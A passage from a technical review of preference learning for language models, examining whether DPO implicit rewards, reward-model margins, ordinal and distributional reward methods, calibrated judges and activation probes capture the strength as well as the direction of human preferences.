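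Chen and colleagues then estimated what perfect training would have achieved. They divided the log-odds of the human votes by β and added the result to the reference model's log-ratio, using a dataset in which four people had judged each pair and trying five values of β from 0.01 to 10. Zephyr-7B-DPO ranked 42% of pairs correctly by raw margin, compared with a median estimate of 99% for perfect training. It ranked 54% correctly by normalized margin, compared with 98%.

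The ideal figures for raw margins look too high. The calculation treats a unanimous vote as odds of about 1,000 to 1, which at β = 10 should move a log-ratio by only 0.69. Zephyr's starting model ranked about 42% of these pairs correctly. A shift that small could produce the lowest reported ideal, 90%, only if the two replies in nearly half of all pairs had total log-probabilities within 0.69 of each other, which is hard to believe when replies run to several sentences. At β = 0.1 the shift would be 69, enough to correct many rankings, so there is probably a real gap between ideal and measured accuracy, though its size is uncertain. The low measured accuracies don't depend on this calculation.

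### Why DPO seldom reverses a ranking

DPO starts with two identical copies of a model, one to train and one to serve as the reference. Every implicit-reward margin therefore starts at zero, and every pair has the same loss, 0.69, whether or not the model ranks it correctly. Training reduces the loss by raising the probability of the preferred reply relative to the other reply, compared with where it started. This can happen without the preferred reply becoming the more likely of the two.

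Chen and colleagues prove that if the reference model's raw margin favors the rejected reply by c, the trained model ranks the pair correctly only once its loss on that pair has fallen to −log σ(βc). With β = 0.1, the loss must fall to 0.47 when c is 5, which is within reach, but to 0.007 when c is 50.

DPO's updates for a pair of replies can shrink while the model still favors the rejected one. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call this premature satisfaction and give an example with β = 1. The reference model favors the rejected reply by 3 in log-probability, and training has reduced that to 1. The implicit-reward margin is now +2, so DPO weights the pair's update at only 12% of the maximum, down from 50% at the start. *AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2025) describes the opposite problem, in which DPO keeps making large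 updates for pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

A reference model can strongly favor the wrong reply, as one pair from HH-RLHF shows. A user who has been asking about VPN services says they will check a review site. The preferred reply is a long paragraph on choosing a VPN, and the rejected one is "You're welcome." The reference model, Pythia 2.8B, favored the rejected reply by 457.6 in log-probability. At β = 0.1, DPO would have to reduce the loss to about 10⁻²⁰ to reverse that preference. After DPO, the average loss on this pair was 3.05, well above its starting value, so training had made even the implicit-reward margin favor the rejected reply.

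Chen and colleagues tracked preference pairs while training GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong rankings when the held-out loss reached its lowest point. The training loss kept falling mainly because margins widened on pairs the model already ranked correctly.

DPO may still have taught the preference, since even perfect training can leave the rejected reply more likely if the reference model favored it strongly enough. Ranking accuracy counts such a pair as wrong, but implicit-reward accuracy counts it as right because it measures only whether training made the preferred reply more likely relative to the other. Yuan and colleagues cite earlier work in which ranking by probability and ranking by implicit reward agreed on only about half of pairs after DPO.

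Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more important in practice because users receive text sampled from the trained model. But the implicit reward is a better starting point for measuring learned preference strength, because the raw margin also reflects length and what the model has learned about which wording is common. Higher ranking accuracy also doesn't guarantee better writing. Early in DPO training, ranking accuracy rose together with the share of replies that a GPT-4 judge preferred to the starting model's. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while that share fell.

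The implicit-reward margin is also ambiguous, because it depends only on ratios of probabilities. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) considers a preferred reply with probability 0.4 and a rejected one with probability 0.1. Halving the rejected reply's probability to 0.05 widens the margin as much as doubling the preferred reply's to 0.8. A large margin may therefore mean that training made the rejected reply less likely without making the preferred one more likely.

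Newer models show a similar pattern. Yuan and colleagues measured raw margins for three models built on Llama-3-8B, using training pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset judged by GPT-4. The best of the three, trained with SimPO, still favored the rejected reply in about 45% of pairs. SimPO drops the reference model and optimizes the length-normalized margin directly, but the test used raw totals, so length may account for some of the errors. All three models are of the 2024 generation and far smaller than today's leading systems.

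To fix this, Yuan and colleagues ignore the reference model whenever it favors the rejected reply. In their example, this raises the pair's influence on training from 12% to 73% of the maximum. It also changes which quantity would show preference strength. Under perfect training, the log-odds would equal β times the raw margin on pairs the reference model had ranked wrongly, and the implicit-reward margin on all other pairs. Anyone reading strength from such a model would therefore need to know which pairs the reference model had ranked wrongly.

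### Implicit rewards on unfamiliar replies

Engineers also use implicit rewards to score new replies and, as in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025), to choose training data. Both uses require margins that are reliable on text the model wasn't trained on.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared implicit reward models with explicit ones, which have a separate scoring layer. They trained both kinds from Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B on one of three preference datasets at a time, then tested them on new pairs from the same dataset and on five other datasets. On new pairs from the training dataset, the two kinds were about equally accurate, with the explicit model more accurate in 52% of experiments. On the other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90%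 of experiments, and the implicit model's accuracy was lower by 3 percentage points on average and 7 at most. The team also used each kind to select replies for two further rounds of training. The chatbot trained with the explicit model's selections beat GPT-4's answers 13.9% of the time, compared with 11.1% for the one trained with the implicit model's.

The difference is surprising because the two kinds of reward model can share a starting model, training data and loss. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces it to how each kind computes its score. An explicit reward model takes a weighted sum of the activations at the end of a reply. Replies that mean the same thing tend to have similar activations, so training that raises the score of "Yes, I agree" tends to raise the scores of its paraphrases too. An implicit reward is calculated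 from the probabilities of the particular tokens in the reply. The probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1, so making "Yes" more likely as the first word leaves less probability for "Certainly", and can lower the reward of a paraphrase that starts that way.

They tested this with statements that a model could agree or disagree with. They wrote four agreeing replies as the preferred ones and four disagreeing replies as the rejected ones. Both kinds of reward model learned to rank these replies perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models scored 100% and the implicit ones about 2%. That is much worse than guessing, so training had made the implicit models rank nearly all the paraphrases in the wrong order.

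With realistic data the effect was smaller and didn't always favor explicit models. These are average accuracies over six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | New pairs from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
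| RewardMATH | New pairs from RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The token explanation fits the results on the paraphrases and the second mathematics dataset well. It doesn't explain why implicit rewards did 10 points better on mathematics and code after training on chat, which Razin and colleagues don't explain either. The gap they found on new UltraFeedback pairs is also much wider than the one Lin and colleagues found with other starting models, so the size of the disadvantage is still uncertain.

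*RMGAP* (2026), a more recent benchmark that tests reward models on diverse preferences, gives a similar result. The implicit reward of a DPO-trained Llama-3.1-8B model averaged 55.4, while an explicit reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B averaged 68.0, though the two had different training data.

Razin and colleagues also tested the rival explanation that implicit rewards do badly because the model must learn to write good replies as well as recognize them. They trained a small model on routes through a network, where a correct route visits every point once and returns to the start. The model's implicit reward distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, but the model never produced a correct route. With β = 0.1, an implicit-reward margin of 1 requires the probability ratio between two routes to change by a factor of only about 22,000, which makes little practical difference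 if the correct route was extremely unlikely to begin with. A model's implicit reward can therefore favor a reply that the model will almost never write.

All these accuracies measure only which reply a model prefers. Razin and colleagues also report the size of the margins between replies, divided by the spread of each model's scores. On new UltraFeedback pairs, this averaged 1.01 for the explicit models and 0.81 for the implicit ones. Larger margins make reinforcement learning easier, but the average ignores which reply scores higher and involves no human grades, so it can't show whether the wide margins fall on the pairs that people felt strongly about.

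### Word order, where strength can be counted

Strength is easier to check when the two options contain the same words in different orders. English speakers usually say "salt and pepper", but "pepper and salt" is also grammatical, and we can count how often people write each in a large collection of text. Length hardly matters because the words are the same, and the comparison doesn't use a reference model. *Language Models Largely Exhibit Human-like Constituent Ordering Preferences* (2025) used the same kind of score difference for the order of larger parts of a sentence, treating values near zero as no clear preference.

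Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models*, took 75 pairs of concepts in eight languages, 600 items in all, and counted both orders in large collections of web text. They then computed the raw margin between the two orders in six open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using four different introductory phrases such as "People always say:". The logistic function turned each margin into a probability to compare with the share in the web text. Llama-3.1-8B matched the text best overall:

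| Language | Pairs with the right order favored | Average error in the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 92.0% | 7.8 points |
| English | 81.0% | 15.6 points |
| Turkish | 80.7% | 20.0 points |
| Arabic | 68.7% | 26.6 points |
| Average of all eight | 78.7% | 19.3 points |

The model favored the more common order about equally often in English and Turkish, but its estimates of strength were worse in Turkish. The Chinese result is less impressive because many of the Chinese pairs appear almost entirely in one order, so a model that confidently picks the right order for those pairs also gets the strength nearly right.

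To test whether Qwen3-4B's activations contain information about preference strength, Yang and colleagues fitted linear probes to them. The probes were trained to predict how far the web-text share was from one half, so a 90% preference counted the same in either direction. They never tested a probe on a pair it had seen in another language during training. The best probe, at layer 14 of 36, had a rank correlation of 0.576 with the true strengths. A sparser version reached 0.522 using about 12 of the 2,560 numbers in the activations.

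Part of that correlation may come from simpler information. The sparser probe already reached 0.37 at the lowest layer, before the model had done much processing. The probes also pooled all eight languages, so a probe could predict stronger preferences than average just by recognizing Chinese. Yang and colleagues argue that the rise toward the middle layers indicates an abstract representation of strength, but separate results for each language would be needed to rule out language recognition as a cause of the rise.

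Yang and colleagues then added the sparser probe's direction to the activations at layer 14. If this direction controlled the strength of preferences, adding it should strengthen them and subtracting it should weaken them. Large additions instead weakened them, making the favored order less likely and the other order more likely. In the example they give for subtraction, "men and women", preferences also weakened, except in Japanese and Chinese, where they barely changed. General disruption of the model would also weaken preferences in both cases, and they report no comparison with a random direction of the same size. The experiment therefore shows that the direction affects the model's preferences, but not that the model uses it to set their strength.

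Word order is also an unusually favorable case, because training text can contain the same pair of words thousands of times, in both orders, while preference datasets usually have only one judgment per comparison. Even for word order, the models recovered the direction of a preference better than its strength.

The more common order also isn't better in the way that accurate medical advice is better than dangerous advice. A model can represent how conventional a phrase is without representing how good a reply is, and its output probabilities mix the two. A medical myth in familiar wording could easily be more probable than a correct answer that few people have written down.

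## Reward-model scores and the strength of human preferences

A reward model scores how good a reply is rather than how likely anyone is to write it, so familiar wording doesn't raise a medical myth's score unless annotators preferred it. The difference between the model's scores for two replies is therefore a more natural place to look for preference strength than output probabilities. Checking these differences requires human judgments of preference strength, usually grades such as "slightly better" and "much better", which are also noisy.

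### How reliable strength labels are

If the grades reflect how strongly annotators prefer a reply, annotators should agree more often about pairs that others graded highly. Khorasani and colleagues tested this on NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset, where annotators grade their preferences from 1 ("slightly better") to 3 ("much better"). They hid one annotator's judgment at a time, kept the case only if the remaining annotators all preferred the same reply, and averaged those annotators' grades. Then they checked whether the hidden annotator also preferred that reply.

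| Average grade from the other annotators | Hidden judgments | Hidden annotator agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

Khorasani and colleagues conclude that strength labels carry information, but they add that the result doesn't show that the grades are equally spaced or calibrated as probabilities. A higher grade could also reflect a clearer question rather than a bigger difference in quality.

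A more basic problem is that the NVIDIA team's filter guarantees the two perfect scores, because it dropped any pair whose three closest scores spanned more than two points. Suppose one annotator puts reply A ahead by 2. Anyone who prefers B gives a score of −1 or lower, at least three points away, so the filter removes the pair. A dissenting vote can remain only where the other two annotators both said "slightly better". The audit's counts are consistent with this. With three votes per pair, a unanimous pair supplies three hidden judgments and a split pair supplies one, so 7,165 judgments from 2,467 pairs imply 118 split pairs, exactly the number of disagreements in the first row.

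Unfiltered labels look much less reliable. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, released the individual judgments behind two datasets:

- MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs. Four annotators compared the replies in each pair, with ties allowed, and marked each preference as slight or significant.
- HelpSteer2, the predecessor of HelpSteer3, has about 12,000 pairs once the ones that NVIDIA had removed for disagreement are put back. Three to five annotators rated each reply from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues counted a difference of one point as a slight preference and a larger one as significant.

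Agreement between annotators, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. A kappa of 0 means annotators agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 means they agree perfectly. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one reply while others significantly preferred the other.

### Why people disagree

Zhang and colleagues call a pair contested if annotators preferred different replies, unless every judgment was a tie or a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs are contested.

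To find out why, they read 100 contested pairs from each dataset, drew up a list of ten causes, and then had three authors label 50 more pairs from each. A pair could have several causes. These were the most common ones that apply to both datasets:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
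| A request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |

In one MultiPref example, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One reply has 356 words and the other has 53. An annotator could reasonably prefer either reply, because some readers want a list of things to consider and others want a quick answer. MultiPref annotators also often disagreed about which of two refusals was better, and such pairs made up 20% of the dataset's contested pairs.

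Labeling the causes of disagreement required judgment, and the three authors agreed only moderately well. Still, errors, which careful checking could resolve, are a minority of the causes. Most of the disagreement comes from people wanting different things, so it isn't the random error that the Bradley–Terry model assumes.

### Margins on agreed, tied and contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues then measured reward models' margins on pairs with different levels of annotator agreement. They trained models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, some with the Bradley–Terry loss and some by regression, which fits each reply's score to its human rating. For each method, they trained one version on a single combined label per pair and another on every annotator's label. They also tested two large public reward models, Nemotron and Skywork.

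An agreed preference is a pair where no annotator rejected the majority's choice, and an agreed tie is a pair that most annotators called a tie. The numbers measure how much each model favored the reply it scored higher, so score differences can't fall below 0 and probabilities can't fall below 50%.

| Reward model | Tested on | Agreed preferences | Agreed ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, 70B | MultiPref | 7.33 | 3.48 |
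| Skywork, 27B | MultiPref | 84% | 76% |
| Bradley–Terry, combined labels | MultiPref | 79% | 66% |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | MultiPref | 67% | 58% |
| Bradley–Terry, combined labels | HelpSteer2 | 75% | 67% |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | HelpSteer2 | 72% | 63% |
| Regression, combined labels | HelpSteer2 | 1.57 | 0.86 |
| Regression, all labels | HelpSteer2 | 0.68 | 0.34 |

Every model has smaller margins on ties than on agreed preferences, very roughly half to 70% as large when the probabilities are converted back to margins. The size of a margin therefore carries some information beyond which reply scored higher, even in models trained without strength labels. But that information might reflect how similar the replies are rather than how strongly people prefer one. Tied replies are probably more alike than other pairs, and almost any score computed from text will be similar for similar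 texts. Scoring the same pairs with a random final layer would show how much of the effect comes from similarity alone.

Contested pairs are harder to reconcile with the view that reward margins measure the strength of preferences. The regression model trained on combined labels gave these pairs an average margin of 1.22, halfway between the averages for ties and agreed preferences. The average rose to 1.34 for pairs with significant preferences on both sides.

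Some margin is appropriate, since a three-to-one split has an ideal Bradley–Terry margin of 1.10. But neither meaning of strength explains why the margin should rise when both sides feel more strongly. If it tracked how many people prefer a reply, opposing votes would shrink it. If it tracked how much better people find the reply on average, strong preferences in opposite directions would largely cancel. For example, if two annotators put A two points ahead and a third puts it two points behind, A is only 0.67 points ahead on average. The margin might still reflect how strongly the majority feels, but then a margin of 1.3 could mean either that everyone mildly prefers the same reply or that people strongly prefer different ones.

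Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small margin predicts strong disagreement among people. They used the area under the ROC curve, which here is the chance that a strongly contested pair has a smaller margin than one that isn't. Guessing would give 50%. Their six Bradley–Terry and regression models scored between 44% and 49%, and training on every annotator's label made little difference.

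Reply length is a plausible explanation. If people prefer longer replies on average, a reward model learns to score them higher, so two replies of very different lengths get a large margin. People who disagree about length will also disagree about these pairs. A single score that reflects most people's preference for detail cannot also show that some people dislike it.

### The Llama 2 margin

Engineers have tried to give reward models more information by training them on the grades. The Llama 2 method, which Meta later dropped, subtracts an amount m from the margin inside the Bradley–Terry loss:

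−log σ(margin − m)

Here m runs from 0 for "negligibly better" to 3 for "significantly better". Suppose two pairs both have a margin of 2, but people found the chosen reply significantly better in the first pair and negligibly better in the second. The loss is 1.31 for the first pair and 0.13 for the second. The slope of the loss is about six times steeper for the first pair, so training widens its margin much faster.

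However, like the ordinary loss, this one keeps falling as the margin grows, whatever the grade. It encourages larger margins for strong preferences but doesn't penalize large margins for weak ones, so a pair labeled "negligibly better" can still end up with a margin of 10.

### Learning the boundaries between grades

Ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories, does pull back margins that are too large. Afsharrad and colleagues applied it to reward models. Their method divides the line of possible margins into intervals, one per grade, and learns the boundaries together with the scores. Annotators don't apply the boundaries perfectly, so the method assumes logistic noise:

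P(grade) = σ(upper boundary − margin) − σ(lower boundary − margin)

For example, "equal" could cover margins from −1 to 1, "slightly better" from 1 to 3, "better" from 3 to 5, and "much better" anything above 5. A margin of 2 would then give a 46% chance of "slightly better", 22% each for "equal" and "better", 5% for "much better", and 5% for any grade favoring the other reply. If the annotator chose "slightly better" but the margin was 6, that grade would have had only a 4% chance, so training would reduce the margin.

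The intervals needn't be equally wide, so nobody has to decide in advance how far "better" is from "slightly better". The overall scale does need a constraint, because if every training pair already falls in the right interval, multiplying all the scores and boundaries by ten lowers the loss further. Afsharrad and colleagues prevent this by penalizing large boundaries.

They then tested whether the margins predict human grades, which range over seven values from −3 to +3, on 448 new HelpSteer2 pairs. For three older methods, they trained the reward model first and fitted the boundaries afterward.

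| Training method | Exact grade | Within one grade | Within two grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss multiplied by the grade | 10.9% | 37.1% | 44.0% |
| Llama 2 margin | 16.1% | 48.7% | 59.6% |
| Grade treated as a chance of winning | 12.9% | 47.8% | 78.1% |
| Ordinal regression | 29.7% | 72.5% | 92.9% |

The improvement looks large partly because the older methods did suspiciously badly. Khorasani and colleagues report that about 22% of HelpSteer2's training pairs are ties. If the test pairs are similar, answering "equal" every time would get more grades exactly right than any of the three older methods did. Ordinal regression got 60.2% of grades exactly right on its training pairs, much better than on the test pairs, so much of what it learned about grades didn't carry over to new text.

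On HelpSteer3's validation pairs, ordinal regression predicted about 55% of grades exactly and 85% to within one grade. The 85% figure, which Afsharrad and colleagues emphasize, is weak evidence that the method predicts strength. A model that picks the right winner and always predicts "better" is within one grade on every pair that isn't a tie, because "better" is the middle of the three grades of preference.

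The 55% is more informative because it exceeds what a model could score by always giving the same grade. In the HelpSteer3 audit, the weakest of the three bands of grades contained 45% of the judgments, the largest share. A model that predicted every winner but always gave the weakest grade would be exactly right on roughly 45% of pairs. The model trained with ordinal regression seems to have learned something about how strongly people preferred a response, as well as which one they preferred, though a filter had removed the sharpest disagreements from the dataset.

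Most of the other results concern rankings. Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models on each of two datasets and compared six methods on two public benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench, which check whether a reward model scores the better reply higher. The main version of ordinal regression had the best average in seven of the twelve comparisons. They also shifted some or all of the training labels by one grade. RewardBench accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, even when they shifted every label, compared with 84.3% for clean labels. They present this as robustness to grading mistakes. But it also means that RewardBench accuracy barely differs between models trained on correct grades and models trained on wrong ones, so a high score there isn't evidence that a model has learned how strong preferences are.

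When a plain Bradley–Terry model ranked a RewardBench pair wrongly, its margin averaged 3.83 in the wrong direction, compared with 0.50 for ordinal regression. Smaller mistakes would be valuable, because a large wrong reward can badly mislead reinforcement learning. But the penalty on large boundaries also keeps all of the scores small, so the difference may partly reflect scale. Dividing each model's average margin on mistakes by its typical margin would show whether ordinal regression made the model less confident when wrong. The number of mistakes also fell, from 433 to 282, and that count doesn't depend on scale.

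### Ranking comparisons by strength

ResponseRank, a method from Kaufmann and colleagues, uses only the order of preference strengths, not the spacing between grades. It can therefore use any signal that tends to rise or fall with strength, such as how quickly annotators answer.

The method first groups comparisons for which the signal means roughly the same thing, such as all those by one annotator. Within each group, it ranks the comparisons from strongest to weakest and adds a dummy comparison with a margin of 0 at the bottom. It then trains the reward model so that its margins reproduce this ranking, using the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to longer rankings. Plackett–Luce picks the first-place comparison with probability proportional to e raised to its margin, removes it, and picks the next from the rest in the same way.

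Suppose an annotator answered one comparison quickly and another slowly, and the reward model gives them margins of 2 and 0.5. The probability of the target ranking is

e² / (e² + e^0.5 + 1) × e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + 1) = 0.74 × 0.62 = 0.46

If the margins were swapped, the probability would be 0.14. The reward model would still pick the right winner in both comparisons, but training favors the original margins because the stronger preference has the larger one. With only one comparison in a group, the formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

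Distances can be learned from this ranking because the items ranked are differences between replies. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 1955 result by Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet, who showed that under reasonable assumptions the order of the differences determines the utilities, up to the choice of zero and unit.

In simulations with known utilities, ResponseRank recovered the distances between utilities better than Bradley–Terry did, as measured by the Pearson Distance Correlation. It also matched Bradley–Terry's results with 61% to 83% of the data. These experiments test graded scores, but on artificial items with simulated response times.

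For real text, Kaufmann and colleagues trained on MultiPref with four different signals and repeated each experiment 30 times. They measured performance on RewardBench 2, another ranking benchmark:

- With agreement among the four annotators as the signal, accuracy rose by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley–Terry. The method matched Bradley–Terry's final result with about 30% fewer pairs.
- With the annotators' own labels of slight or clear preference, it rose by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.
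- Response time did poorly, perhaps because annotators spent part of that time filling in other questions about each pair.
- Random strengths gave no benefit on this benchmark. They did improve accuracy on new MultiPref pairs, so some of the method's gain on that dataset comes from reduced overfitting and not from information about strength.

The language results therefore show that rankings improved, but nobody measured whether the gaps between scores better matched the strength of people's preferences. The signal that helped most measured how many people agreed. People's own ratings of how strongly they felt added little, although MultiPref has only two levels of strength and one is much more common than the other.

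### Scores as distributions

Zhang and colleagues used a different remedy, replacing each reply's single score with a normal distribution that has its own mean and variance. The difference between two replies' scores then also has a distribution, which they divided into grades. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a significant preference. They trained the model to match the predicted share of each grade to the annotators' labels.

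Suppose reply A scores 1 point higher than reply B on average. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of people slightly prefer A and almost nobody prefers B. If the standard deviation is 3, it predicts that 43% significantly prefer A and 20% significantly prefer B. An ordinary reward model would give the same margin in both cases.

Compared with Bradley–Terry models trained on combined labels, this raised the area under the curve for detecting contested pairs from 0.458 to 0.615 on MultiPref and from 0.482 to 0.582 on HelpSteer2. Accuracy at picking the preferred reply changed by at most 0.1 percentage points. A version that predicts the share of annotators who give each rating from 1 to 5 reached an area of 0.648 on HelpSteer2, with slightly lower accuracy. So these models learned something about human judgments that ranking accuracy doesn't measure,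 though a detector with an area of 0.6 still makes many mistakes.

In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), a language model reads a reply, and its probabilities for the tokens that stand for whole-number ratings form the distribution of scores. Training maximizes the probability that a rating drawn for the chosen reply is higher than one drawn for the rejected reply.

The paper argues that a wide distribution can express uncertainty and that one with two peaks can express disagreement. But with one label per pair, its training objective moves every chosen reply toward the top rating and every rejected reply toward the bottom, whether they differ by a typo or by dangerous advice. The bounded scale keeps the scores from growing without limit, but it provides no information about where between the ends a reply belongs. An optional second method provides some of that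 information by labeling replies as good, normal or bad and restricting each to the matching part of the scale.

The best model averaged 74.2 on four ranking benchmarks, 2.9 points above the best earlier system in the comparison. Adding the quality labels changed the averages by between −0.3 and +0.7 points. The paper also presents its score distributions as evidence that the scores reflect absolute quality. Labels of good, normal and bad can provide a coarse measure of absolute quality, but they don't show how much better one good reply is than another.

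### Matching the share of people who agree

If people disagree because they want different things, several reward models may represent them better than one. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) aim for pairwise calibration, which means that the weighted share of reward models that score A higher should equal the share of people who prefer A. If 70% of people prefer A, models holding 70% of the total weight should score it higher. The size of each model's margin doesn't matter, so even models that only rank outputs can together give a graded answer.

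The number of models needed provably grows only in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the average squared error in the predicted share. The first model in the collection is trained on the observed shares, and each later model is trained on the remaining errors, with the weights adjusted each time. On four datasets, collections of two to four models had a lower error than any single model could achieve.

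That comparison is weaker than it sounds because it treats a single model's prediction as all or nothing. If a share p of people choose the majority's reply, a model that always sides with the majority has a squared error of (1 − p)². Answering 50% every time has an error of (p − 0.5)², which is lower whenever p is below 0.75. The average p was 63% in MultiPref, so even two models that always disagreed, and therefore always predicted 50% together, would have a lower error than the best single model there. The result for Reddit summaries is more convincing because the average p was 84%, so two such models would have a higher error. A fairer comparison would use the probabilities that a single Bradley–Terry model gives through its margins.

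A judge can instead state the share directly. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to read two replies and write down the probability that B is better. One of its methods needs only one vote per pair and uses reinforcement learning with the reward 1 − (q − y)², where q is the stated probability and y is 1 if the voter chose B and 0 otherwise. Suppose 70% of voters prefer B. Stating 100% earns 0.70 on average, stating 50% earns 0.75, and stating 70% earns 0.79. Stating the true share earns the most, so a judge can learn the shares from single votes on many different pairs, as a Bradley–Terry model can in principle.

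Li and colleagues compared this method with probabilities taken from the untrained judge's preference for the token "A" or "B". They also tried temperature scaling, which divides the scores behind those two probabilities by one fitted number and changes nothing else. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in the predicted share:

| Judge | Untrained | After temperature scaling | After reinforcement learning |
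|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 34 points | 29 points | 28 points |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 42 points | 34 points | 30 points |

Training helped both judges, but fitting a single number produced most of the improvement. Evidently, the untrained judges were too confident, but their confidence already contained some information about the strength of preferences. The remaining errors are large if the goal is to distinguish a 60% preference from an 80% one.

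The shares in this experiment also came from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which cast ten votes per test pair while playing randomly chosen characters. Characters played by one model may disagree in different ways from real people. Li and colleagues also tested the judges on a dataset with three human annotators per pair, where the Gemma judge agreed with the majority 73% of the time and GPT-4 66%. That comparison measures only whether a judge picked the reply most annotators preferred, so it's still unknown how well the judges' probabilities match the shares in a human population.

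## Reading human preferences from a model's activations

Training a reward model changes a whole network so that its scores match people's choices. An ordinary language model may already contain information about what people prefer, even though it doesn't produce a score. To look for it, researchers have the model read two replies, without asking it to judge them, and fit a linear probe to its activations. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) instead probes a model while it rates replies, and *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) probes for the model's own choices.

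### From two replies to a margin

The model reads the prompt followed by reply A, then separately the prompt followed by reply B. Researchers save the activations from one layer, either at the last token or averaged over the reply, and subtract B's from A's. They then fit the probe to these differences and test it on new pairs.

Real layers have thousands of numbers, but suppose one had only two. If its activations were (3, 1) for A and (1, 2) for B, the difference would be (2, −1). With probe weights of 0.5 and −0.2, the margin would be 0.5 × 2 + (−0.2) × (−1) = 1.2. If the probe uses the same logistic loss as a reward model, that margin corresponds to a 77% chance that people prefer A.

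*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) found that probes worked about equally well on the last token's activations and on the average over the reply. Including the prompt in the average made preferred and rejected replies indistinguishable, presumably because the prompt is the same for both replies and dilutes the difference. The probes were most accurate in the middle-to-late layers.

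### Three errors in one study

*Relational Preference Encoding in Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) shows how easily such tests go wrong. Kirin studied Ouro-2.6B, an open model that passes text through the same stack of layers four times, and saved the activations after each pass. Kirin used preference data from HH-RLHF and kept the model's weights fixed.

In the first version, from April 2026, Kirin reported that a small neural network given both replies' activations picked the preferred reply 95.2% of the time. A linear probe on the difference between the two replies' activations scored 84.5%. Another linear probe, which classified each reply separately as preferred or rejected, scored 21.75%, far below chance. Kirin concluded that the model stores preference mainly as a relation between two replies.

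Full reward models get only 72% to 75% of HH-RLHF pairs right, so 95.2% was suspiciously high. Kirin audited the work, published a correction in July, and later reran the measurements for a third version:

| Reader | First version | Third version | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network reading both replies | 95.2% | 64.7% | Preferred reply always came first |
| Linear probe on the difference | 84.5% | 61.5% | Test data mirrored training data |
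| Linear probe on single replies | 21.75% | 54.9% | Training data included the other reply |

The network's score had a constant offset in favor of the first reply, and Kirin had always tested it with the preferred reply first. If the content of two replies moves the score by 0.4 toward the wrong one, but the offset adds 1.26 for the first reply, the total favors the preferred reply by 0.86 and the test counts a mistake as a success. The network was right only 19.2% of the time when the preferred reply came second. Scoring every pair in both orders and taking half the difference between the two scores controls for this by canceling the offset.

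The offset also created a false impression of how training went:

| Training pass | Accuracy, preferred reply first | Accuracy, using both orders | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.0% | 63.7% | +0.53 |
| 2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | +1.26 |
| 3 | 88.6% | 65.0% | +0.83 |
| 4 | 67.0% | 65.3% | −0.04 |
| 5 | 63.0% | 65.3% | −0.12 |

Accuracy hardly changed when it was measured with the replies in both orders, although Kirin had first interpreted the rise and fall as a peak followed by overfitting. The first version included a check that swapped the replies, and the scores in the two orders had a correlation of −0.94. But a constant offset doesn't affect a correlation, so the check did not reveal the offset.

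The 84.5% came from a leak between the training and test data. Kirin entered each pair twice, once as preferred minus rejected and once as rejected minus preferred, then split the rows into training and test sets without keeping pairs together. Some test rows were therefore training rows with every sign reversed. A linear probe that has memorized a row also gets the reversed row right, because reversing the sign of every input reverses the sign of the weighted sum.

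A similar leak pushed the single-reply probe below chance. For 74% of the test replies, the other reply from the same pair was in the training data. The two replies share a conversation but have opposite labels, so a probe that had memorized the conversation tended to give the test reply the other reply's label, which was wrong. The control for both leaks is to assign whole pairs to either training or testing and check that no pair appears in both.

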